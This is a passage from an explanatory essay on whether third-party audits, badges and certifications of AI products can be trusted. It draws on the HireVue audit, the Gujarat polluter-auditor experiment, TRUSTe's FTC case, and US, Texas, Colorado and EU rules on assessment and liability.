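### HireVue and "work as advertised"

The other vendor was HireVue, which sells software for video interviews and candidate assessments. In January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced that an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) had concluded that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and well-known critic of harmful algorithms, founded ORCAA.

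ORCAA audited one use of HireVue's assessments, for early-career candidates, according to HireVue's release, so the audit doesn't cover all of the company's assessments. ORCAA's report (2021) describes collecting concerns, choosing the most serious, talking to HireVue's experts and reviewing documents on how the company tested its algorithms. For each priority concern, the report lists steps HireVue planned to take. This is a sensible way to find problems, but a list of planned fixes doesn't show that the company has made them, or that they work.

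Alex Engler, an AI policy researcher, objected to how HireVue presented the result. In an article reposted by Low (2021), *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, Engler wrote that the audit "supposedly exonerated" the company's algorithms. In a later paper for Brookings, Engler argued that auditing alone won't produce accountability and proposed audit standards that regulators would enforce.

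Lindsey Zuloaga of HireVue defended the company by saying it had engaged O'Neil "to look at different stakeholder concerns and how to address those concerns", according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. The article includes a clarification that O'Neil's work was not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's algorithms. Chief executive Kevin Parker told Fortune (2021) that HireVue always looked for bias in its data and discarded datasets that led to different outcomes between groups.

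Both descriptions of the audit can be true, but only the more flattering one is short enough for a headline. Like the 2023 Armilla warranty, the phrase "work as advertised" depends on what the vendor advertises.

### Which problems would recur in voluntary assessments?

A voluntary assessment of an AI product doesn't depend on a legal definition that can be narrowed, so New York's first problem wouldn't recur in the same form. The vendor and the assessor agree on which product, use and questions to cover. The scope may be just as narrow. Buyers can see this if the assessor describes the scope as fully as Wilson and colleagues did, but not if they are shown only a badge.

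Assessments of other AI products would also suffer from poor data, because assessors depend on records that the vendor or its customers hold. Pooling results across customers can mislead buyers outside hiring too. If medical coding software is 96.7% accurate at nine hospitals and 80% accurate at a tenth hospital of the same size, its average accuracy is 95%. The tenth hospital could not learn its own accuracy from that average, even if the assessor reported it honestly. Buyers should ask for results by customer or type of case, the number of cases behind each figure, and how many cases the assessor left out.

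Vendors would be freer to opt out than employers are in New York, where the law at least requires some employers to publish audit results. A vendor can decline an assessment, have only its best product assessed, or keep a bad report to itself and hire another assessor. Published assessments are mostly favourable, but because of this selection, that is weak evidence that the products are good.

Unlike a job applicant in New York, a company buying software can refuse to sign until it has seen the evidence. It can ask the vendor to list every outside assessment of the product in the past two years, including unfinished and unpublished ones, and to provide the full reports. If the contract makes that list a binding statement, the vendor takes a legal risk by leaving out unfavorable ones.

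## Does it matter that the seller pays the assessor?

The seller of an AI product usually chooses its assessor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. An assessor that fails many products may lose that business to a more lenient one. Evidence from other fields shows that this conflict of interest can make audit reports badly misleading, and that auditors can become much more honest when someone else hires and pays them.

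### Who hires whom at the Responsible AI Institute

Under the Responsible AI Institute's 2022 rules, a company hired its own auditor from among those the Institute had trained and accredited. The same auditor generally carried out the yearly renewal audits. It would already know the system and its past weaknesses, but it also stood to lose several years of fees if it upset the client. One rule limited shopping around by barring a company with a suspended certificate from switching auditors until the suspension ended.

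A company could dispute its score by writing to the firm that had audited it. If the firm took more than 120 days to decide, the company won automatically. The deadline protected companies from slow auditors, but it also let an auditor give in to a client by doing nothing. The company's customers had no equivalent way to dispute a score that seemed too high.

The Responsible AI Institute now emphasises its independence. On its home page, it calls itself "the standard-setter and the verifier" and says it issues "badges, not certifications". On its *Membership* page, it promises "No vendor agenda. No commercial stake in your AI systems." But it also lists assurance badges there among the things members get, and on an older page it said that its money comes mainly from annual membership fees. The Institute therefore has a financial interest in keeping its members, even if it has no stake in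 their products.

The chipmaker AMD, for example, joined the Responsible AI Institute as a member and in 2026 earned a governance badge after what the Institute called a "rigorous, independent evaluation". AMD's head of responsible AI also praises the Institute's working groups on its home page. AMD doesn't control the Institute, so in ISO and IEC's terms the doubt is about the Institute's impartiality, not its independence.

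Nothing suggests that AMD didn't deserve its badge. The Responsible AI Institute is a nonprofit with many members, so losing one would probably do it little harm. But failing many members could be expensive. The Institute keeps a public registry of organisations with badges. A buyer would learn more if the registry also showed how many had applied and failed.

### What became of the Canadian application

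In 2022 the Institute was seeking approval for its certification scheme from the Standards Council of Canada, the national body that accredits certifiers. Cybersecurity Law Report described approval as likely by summer 2023.

That year, the Council included the scheme in a pilot at ATB Financial, a financial institution in Alberta. The system under assessment suggested topics for staff to discuss with customers. According to the Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI*, the Institute adapted its questions to the system, reviewed the evidence, scored the answers and then gave the system a provisional certification. ATB was a member of the Institute and had built up its responsible AI work with the Institute's support.

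The Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) discloses that the Institute both owned the scheme and acted as assessor, with testing help from Fairly AI but no formal auditor. The Institute couldn't coach ATB during the pilot, and it removed or changed about five of roughly 100 questions as a result of the work. The pilot was a reasonable way to improve the questions, but it couldn't show whether an outside auditor would have given the same score.

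The Council's report records neither an approval nor a refusal of the scheme. The next step it describes is a programme to accredit firms that certify companies' AI management systems to ISO/IEC 42001, which is a different kind of certification. On an older page, the Institute still calls its assessments "independent and accredited". The Institute accredited its own auditors, so a buyer who sees the word "accredited" should ask who gave the accreditation.

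### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should pay comes from factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant hires and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half to a new system with four changes:

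- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

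Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. When the colleges took their own measurements, they found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably making up readings.

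The results across all pollutants show how much the new system helped.

| Share of pollution readings | Plant hires and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Actually within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, about one in three passes was false under the old system (29/85) and about one in 13 under the new one (5/67). The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

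Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under one system with its reports under the other and still found the difference, so better auditors don't fully explain the improvement.

Gujarat already had several of the safeguards that people propose for AI. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. These rules did little while the plant chose the auditor and almost nobody checked the readings.

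The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all four together. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring has a reason not to measure. Non-randomized evidence from the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy also helped.

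How far this applies to AI depends on the claim being assessed. An assessor can recheck whether software codes 95% of charts correctly, much as the colleges rechecked a chimney's emissions, but it is much harder to recheck whether a company's governance is "responsible". The incentives also differ. Gujarat's plants had to submit their audits to a regulator that had cut off utilities at about 10% of them in the previous year. An AI vendor can usually withhold a bad voluntary report, so it has less reason to want a false one.

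### The TRUSTe seal

A closer parallel to an AI badge is the privacy seal that TRUSTe, a US company, sold to websites for up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular sites using automated tests by the security firm SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor entered a new email address in each sign-up form to count the resulting junk mail, and installed each site's downloads to look for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one.

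Sites with the seal still did worse when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads. This addresses the objection that sites seeking seals tend to be complex commercial ones, which have more ways to fail such tests. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe looked for different things. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. The study is therefore weak evidence that TRUSTe misapplied its rules, but better evidence that the seal misled people who took it as a general sign of safety. Edelman disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

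TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to make changes first. The finding and TRUSTe's figures could both be right. Suppose 1,000 sites apply, of which 100 are bad, and the assessor refuses 120, including 55 of the bad ones. It has caught more than half of the bad sites, but 45 of the 880 sites it certifies (5.1%) are still bad. If only 2.5% of other sites are bad, a site with the seal is about twice as likely to be bad as one without it, because bad sites were much more likely to apply.

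BBBOnLine, a rival to TRUSTe run by the Better Business Bureau, also charged the sites it certified but examined them in more detail. Only three of its 287 sites in the study, or about 1%, were untrustworthy. That is too few sites to rule out luck, but it suggests that a strict assessor can do good work even when the seller pays. Strict assessors may find it harder to stay in business, however. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman was writing, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. TRUSTe, which relied mainly on sites' self-assessments, had certified 1,554 sites by January 2006.

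TRUSTe also failed to do some of the checks it had promised. In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual recertifications between 2006 and January 2013, while claiming on its website that every seal holder got one each year. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a nonprofit after it became for-profit in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its checks and corporate status. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March.

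TRUSTe said the missed reviews were less than 10% of the total, according to Winston & Strawn's *Seal program TRUSTe settles FTC charges*. But people who saw the seal couldn't tell which sites had missed a review. The companies that had paid for the reviews had little reason to complain, since they kept the seal without being reviewed again.

The penalty came to less than $200 for each missed review. Consumer groups called it far too low to deter future violations. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* reports that the FTC defended the sum as "a significant portion" of what clients had paid for those reviews. That wording suggests TRUSTe may have kept some of the fees.

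The company is now called TrustArc and sells an AI certification that comes with a TRUSTe seal. TrustArc's *Responsible AI Certification* lists NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI as its "pillars", and TrustArc promises an annual review. Before awarding the seal, TrustArc advises the client on how to close gaps in its practices, so TrustArc partly judges its own advice. A buyer has good reason to ask for the date of the latest annual review, although failures that ended in 2013 don't show that the AI certificate is bad.

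### Does reputation keep assessors honest?

Defenders of letting the seller pay reply that credibility is all an assessor has to sell. Suppose an assessor could earn $20,000 by passing a bad product, but would lose $2 million in future profits if anyone found out. It should refuse as long as the chance of exposure is above 1%. The same reasoning suggests that large, established assessors are safer than new ones, because they have more to lose.

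The argument assumes that exposure is reasonably likely and that customers leave when it happens. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, yet the market for them continued. The plants chose their auditors and wanted to pass, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors win business.

TRUSTe's customers were also the websites it certified, not the people who relied on its seal. Edelman suggests that well-behaved early members earned users' trust in the seal, and that worse sites could later benefit from that trust because users were slow to learn. None of the 28 sites on TRUSTe's list in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of those on the list eight years later. This trend is approximate, because Edelman judged the older lists by the sites' more recent behaviour. TRUSTe also reported that none of the 3,416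 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

The same conflict of interest affects credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Reputation should work better when the buyer chooses the assessor and soon learns whether the assessment was right. A hospital finds out within months if its coding software is making many more mistakes than the assessor reported, and it can tell other hospitals. The hospital might wait years to find out that a vendor's governance badge meant little, and even then it couldn't easily blame the assessor.

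The conflict is also weaker when the assessor doesn't depend on repeat business. The university researchers who audited pymetrics' hiring tool at the company's expense needed further audit work less than a firm that only does audits would.

### What accreditation adds

Accreditation is a check on certifiers. One that usually certifies factories' quality procedures may know very little about training data. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that the market is new and so needs specific criteria for the competence of certifiers' staff.

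MHM Advisory was Canada's first accredited certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, according to *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025). The Standards Council of Canada accredited MHM while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft, then began moving the firm to the final version. Jose Costa of MHM warns against cheap certificates from unaccredited firms. Costa has a commercial interest in this warning, since MHM sells accredited certificates, but is right that no independent body has checked the other firms' competence or impartiality.

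Accreditation should catch certifiers that are incompetent or openly break the rules. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, as in Gujarat, where the auditors were also certified. ISO/IEC 42006 also applies only to management systems, so it gives a buyer no assurance about a badge for a single product. Sartoretto reports that the Canadian pilot found ISO/IEC 42001 deliberately general. In riskier settings, it needs to be combined with a sector-specific scheme that has testable criteria and sampling rules.

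Brundage and colleagues went further in January 2026, calling for an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI companies, with tiers and endorsements for specialists. They also want governments to set up an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Accreditation would then be something like a licence, though only for audits of the most advanced developers. A body that rechecked audits would address Gujarat's problem better than one that only checked auditors' qualifications.

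### Changing who pays

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited company. Insurers, business customers in high-stakes sectors, a pool run by a regulator, or an industry body funded by a levy could pay instead. They find too little evidence to recommend one, and cite the Gujarat study as one of the few exceptions. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no law anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

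A pool needn't cost much. If 20 hospitals each pay $200,000 a year for the same coding software, a 2% levy would raise $80,000 a year, which could pay for a thorough test and several repeats after updates. Getting the hospitals to organise it is difficult, because each would prefer to read a report that the others had paid for. Having insurers pay avoids that problem, but an insurer whose payouts are capped at a year's fee may have too little at stake to pay for a good test.

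Even if someone else paid the assessor, the seller would keep some power. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI developers take part in evaluations voluntarily, so an assessor may soften its findings to keep its access to future models. A contract that requires the vendor to give access to any qualified assessor would help more than only changing who pays.

Random assignment prevents the seller from picking a lenient assessor, but it only works if there are enough good assessors. A firm that is excellent at attacking chatbots may know nothing about billing codes, so the assessor should be drawn from firms with the right skills. For some products, there may be only two or three such firms.

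### Checking and publishing the results

Repeat audits deter careless work even if they are rare. If a second assessor rechecks 20% of reports at random, an assessment firm that files ten false reports has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8^10). The second assessor has to examine the same version of the product, because otherwise the first can blame an update for any difference. Rechecks also work better for tests than for interviews, which nobody can repeat exactly.

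Publishing full reports lets buyers see what the assessor did, but if sellers can choose which reports to publish, buyers may see only the good ones, as probably happened with New York's hiring audits. A public register that listed every assessment when it began would make missing reports obvious. Edelman suggests requiring certifiers to publish the complaints they receive about the companies they certify. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, recommends that professional bodies for AI assurance keep public registers of members and publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases.

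Liability would give assessors a more direct reason to take care. TRUSTe sold certifications but refused responsibility for them, and its terms prohibited users from relying on them. Edelman proposes that certifiers should be liable when they fail to meet a reasonable standard of care. Liability does little to deter an assessor with no money, which is why Partnership on AI also wants assessors to carry professional indemnity insurance once the market offers it. Liability could also make assessors more cautious in what they write, and a report full of disclaimers would be of little use to a hospital.

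A single buyer can get much of the benefit without waiting for reform. A hospital could name three qualified assessors and pick one at random. The vendor would pay the fee to the hospital in advance, and the hospital would pass it on to the assessor whatever the result. The assessor would send its full report to the hospital and the vendor at the same time. The hospital's own expert would then recheck a random 80 of the 400 test charts. If the assessor had wrongly marked 5% of the 400 charts as correct, the recheck would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of those errors.

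## What legal weight does an assessment carry?

A company that deploys a certified AI product is usually still responsible for the harm it causes. If a hospital's coding software overcharges patients, the patients and their insurers will seek repayment from the hospital first, and the hospital can then try to recover its losses from the vendor. A certificate may help the hospital show that it chose the software with care. It helps much less if nobody at the hospital read the assessment report, or if staff kept using the software after noticing the errors.

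Texas has made the use of a recognised framework part of a legal defence. Colorado passed a similar provision but repealed it before it took effect.

### The Texas defence

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Moore & Van Allen's *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws*. Among other things, it bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), a defendant is not liable if it discovers its own violation through:

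- feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including red-teaming
- following guidelines from a state agency
- an internal review, provided the defendant substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk framework

NIST's framework therefore matters only to a company that relies on an internal review. A company that found the problem by red-teaming, for example, doesn't need to follow a framework.

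Either a vendor or a buyer can use the defence if the state sues it, but it must meet the conditions itself. Suppose an employer's internal review finds that a manager set up a hiring tool to reject women. To use the defence, the employer would have to show that its own practices substantially comply with a recognised framework. The vendor's NIST-aligned badge does not cover the employer's practices.

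The act doesn't give certificates any special status. An outside assessor's tests could help a company discover a violation, but a clean certificate wouldn't trigger the defence, because it means the assessor found nothing wrong.

The defence is also narrow. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so the defence doesn't help against a patient who sues over a bill or a rejected applicant who sues under another discrimination law. And because the act requires intent, an employer whose tool unintentionally selects fewer women probably hasn't violated it and wouldn't need the defence.

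Federal law could still override the act. When signing it, the governor wrote that if federal law prohibited states from enforcing AI rules, agencies should protect the state's federal funding. By June 2026 neither Congress nor a court had blocked such state laws, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor.

### Colorado's repealed defence

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given NIST's framework a bigger role. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent high-risk AI from discriminating. A company that found and fixed a violation could have defended itself by showing that it otherwise complied with NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent. As in Texas, a vendor's compliance would not have protected its customers.

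No company ever used this defence. Lawmakers postponed the act from February to June 2026 after failing to agree on changes, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that it also drops the annual impact assessments but retains duties to disclose the use of AI and keep records. GLACIS still considers NIST alignment sound practice, but notes that alignment is "no longer a codified legal defense in Colorado".

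Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. In mid-2026 LawFuel reported that a court had put enforcement on hold until 14 days after a ruling on a motion by xAI. The company would file that motion only after the state had finished writing its rules, so enforcement may start late.

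The replacement also changes how vendors and buyers share liability. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* contrasts the original law's joint and several liability with the new law's comparative fault. Suppose a vendor and an employer owe $500,000 for a discriminatory hiring tool, and the vendor is 70% at fault. Under joint and several liability, the employer could have to pay the whole sum and then try to recover $350,000 from the vendor. Under comparative fault, the employer owes only $150,000.

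But the new law also limits the vendor's liability to uses that the vendor intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract. If an employer uses a scheduling tool to choose whom to promote, the vendor may owe nothing. An assessment's scope statement, which lists the uses the assessor examined, could become important evidence in such a dispute.

### What bank supervisors expect

US banks have more guidance on this than most AI buyers. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners to use when reviewing a bank's AI. Under the heading "Assurance", the OCC groups vendor risk, testing, documentation and independent challenge (a critical review by people who didn't build or buy the system). All four are meant to provide evidence that a bank's controls over its AI continue to work. A certificate that a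 vendor earned before the sale can supply only part of that evidence, because it doesn't cover what the bank does with the product afterwards.

The OCC's framework ties the amount of checking to the consequences of a failure. More serious uses may call for "more independent validation" and closer human oversight. In its example, a simple agent authorised to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may also depend on how important the use is. A bank could reasonably accept a vendor's certificate for a tool that drafts internal memos, but for an agent that makes payments it would want its own tests or tests by an assessor it chose.

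According to the law firm's summary, a bank may also reassess a use before deployment and after material changes, and may adapt its validation when it relies on a vendor's model that changes continuously. A certificate for an earlier version of the model would not meet the need to assess the current one.

The OCC's supervisory framework sets no requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). It still gives banks a good idea of what examiners may ask.

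In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which allows "internal or outside parties" to validate a vendor's product. Under the guidance, the bank should still oversee the outside work and fit it into its own risk management. It should also understand how the model works, monitor it, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. The agencies say the same principles apply even though banks often can't get a vendor's code or data.

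Suppose a bank buys a model that predicts that 4% of its new loans will default, and an assessor has confirmed the model's accuracy on national data. The bank makes 5,000 loans, expects 200 defaults and gets 300. Chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 30, so the model is almost certainly wrong for this bank's customers. The assessor may have been correct about the national data, but only the bank has the records needed to find the problem.

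An outside certificate therefore can't replace the bank's own work under this guidance, though an outside validation can do much of it. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Examiners can't act against a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

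### Shared certificates for banks' vendors

The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), issued by the Federal Reserve Board, FDIC and OCC, covers a bank's dealings with vendors generally. It lets a bank consider independent certifications when it investigates a vendor, and suggests that the bank also ask whether the certificate's scope is relevant to the service it is buying. For example, a vendor's governance badge may not cover its new fraud detector.

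In September 2026 the agencies proposed a looser replacement. It would acknowledge that banks can use the results of auditors' and consultants' work and take part in standard-setting organisations, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. This could make certificates more useful, because a bank that explained why it trusted one would be harder to criticise. The bank would still be liable for what its vendors do in regulated activities. The proposal is not final, and the agencies have extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

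The FDIC also wants to help create a body that would set standards for banks' vendors and certify them. A draft term sheet, *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), describes a voluntary partnership between government and industry. The FDIC is working on it with trade groups for banks and financial technology companies, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). The vendors' groups would prefer standards that their members can easily meet, but the banks' groups have a reason to resist lenient standards because banks pay when a vendor fails.

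The plan is attractive mainly because it would save work. If 50 small banks each spend 40 hours asking the same vendor the same questions, they spend 2,000 hours in total, and the vendor answers 50 times. One good assessment could replace most of that. Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus* argues that the plan could free staff to study what is particular to their bank, such as the effect on its customers and the terms of its contract, but would not replace each bank's own risk analysis.

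### When a seller's claim is false

A vendor that advertises a false accuracy figure can face action from the FTC, which polices deceptive business claims. In April 2025 the FTC announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found the tool was only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than a coin toss.

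The FTC alleged that the tool's model was built to classify academic writing, while Workado promoted the tool for other material such as blog posts. A similar gap arises when a vendor tests a product on patients who differ from a hospital's own, but here the company's advertising hid the gap. An assessment limited to academic essays could have been accurate without supporting the claim that customers saw.

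The FTC's final order of August 2025 bars Workado from making claims about how well its products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The company must keep that evidence and tell customers about the order. A careful third-party test could serve as such evidence, so assessments have some legal value to honest vendors. The label "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" wouldn't help here, because it doesn't concern accuracy.

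The order did not require Workado to pay its customers. Private companies can't sue under the FTC Act, so a buyer that wants its money back needs a claim under its contract or another law. The FTC can also pursue a certifier, as it did with TRUSTe.

### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act makes assessment compulsory for high-risk systems. The provider, which is the company that puts the system on the market, must show that the system meets the act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The provider can often do the assessment itself, but sometimes it must bring in a *notified body*, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated.

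| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| AI for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other uses on the act's list | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition | The provider, if it fully applies the EU's harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products that already need outside approval, including many medical devices | A notified body, under the rules for that product |

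A European employer shouldn't assume that an outsider has checked a hiring tool with a CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, because the vendor may have done the whole assessment itself. Software that predicts sepsis would normally go to a notified body, because the EU's medical device rules require it. Hospital billing software probably isn't high-risk.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Until those dates, a vendor that advertises full compliance is describing its own preparations, although some of the act's other rules, such as its bans on certain uses, already apply.

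A provider that follows harmonised standards can get a *presumption of conformity*, which means that an authority that doubts the system has to show what is wrong with it. The presumption extends only to requirements that the standards cover. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal.

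NIST's framework isn't a harmonised standard, so following it doesn't create this presumption. The distinction makes sense because the EU act sets requirements that a product must meet, whereas NIST lets each organisation choose its own risk tolerance and thresholds. A provider can reuse records it kept for the NIST framework, such as bias test results, but it has to show that they satisfy each article of the EU act.

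Buyers have duties too. A company that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. The buyer must do all of this even when a notified body has approved the provider's assessment.

### Who may rely on the assessor's report?

The assessor's contract is usually with the vendor, so a hospital that relies on a mistaken report may have no right to compensation. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants who had carelessly audited a company weren't liable for negligence to a lender that had relied on their report. The judges feared that one mistake could otherwise expose an auditor to claims from an unlimited number of strangers. Many states now allow such a claim if the assessor knew that a particular person or small group would rely on the work.

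A seal aimed at the public can create a broader duty. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a shopper sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal. The publisher hadn't sold the shoes, but it had endorsed them to increase both their sales and its own. The ruling is encouraging for buyers of AI products with badges, but the shopper was physically injured, and courts are generally more reluctant to make a careless party pay for purely financial losses, such as those from miscoded charts.

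Assessors try to avoid such claims through disclaimers. A typical report says that it is for the client's use only, that it describes one version on one date, that the assessor relied on the client's information without verifying all of it, and that it doesn't guarantee future performance. The assessor may also limit its liability to its fee. Some of these disclaimers are accurate statements of the assessment's limits, and the one about the version is useful to buyers. The restriction to the client's use does the most damage to a buyer's claim, because it can defeat the argument that the assessor expected the buyer to rely on the report.

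A buyer can ask the assessor for a *reliance letter*, which gives the buyer the right to rely on the report as if it were a client. Lenders often get these letters for property surveys. The assessor will probably charge for the letter and cap its liability. If the assessor refuses to let any customer rely on a report that the vendor uses to win customers, the buyer should give the report less weight.

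### Turning a badge into a promise

The buyer usually has a better claim against the vendor, since the two have a contract. But software contracts commonly contain an *entire agreement* clause, under which only the written contract counts. The badge on the vendor's website and the accuracy figure in its sales presentation may then not be binding as contractual promises. Even if the contract mentions the badge, the vendor may be promising only that it held the badge on the day of signing.

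For coding software, a hospital could replace "certified responsible AI" with terms like these:

- The software codes at least 95% of charts without error each month, measured on 400 charts that the hospital picks at random and an agreed expert checks.
- The version in use is the one in the attached assessment report, and the vendor gives 30 days' notice before changing the base model.
- After such a change, the vendor pays for a new test, and the hospital can keep the old version until the software passes.
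- The vendor tells the hospital within ten days if an assessor suspends or withdraws a certificate.
- If accuracy stays below 95% for two months running, the hospital can cancel, get back its fees for those months and recover the cost of correcting the extra errors.

The last term gives the hospital little protection if another clause caps the vendor's liability at a year's fee. The hospital needs a higher cap for claims under this term, and a vendor with enough insurance or assets to pay them. It should also check whether the contract excludes "consequential losses", since a vendor might argue that these include revenue lost to rejected bills.

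A large hospital group can negotiate all this, while a small clinic may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. The clinic can at least choose a monthly contract over a three-year one, so it can leave if its own checks show the software is performing badly.
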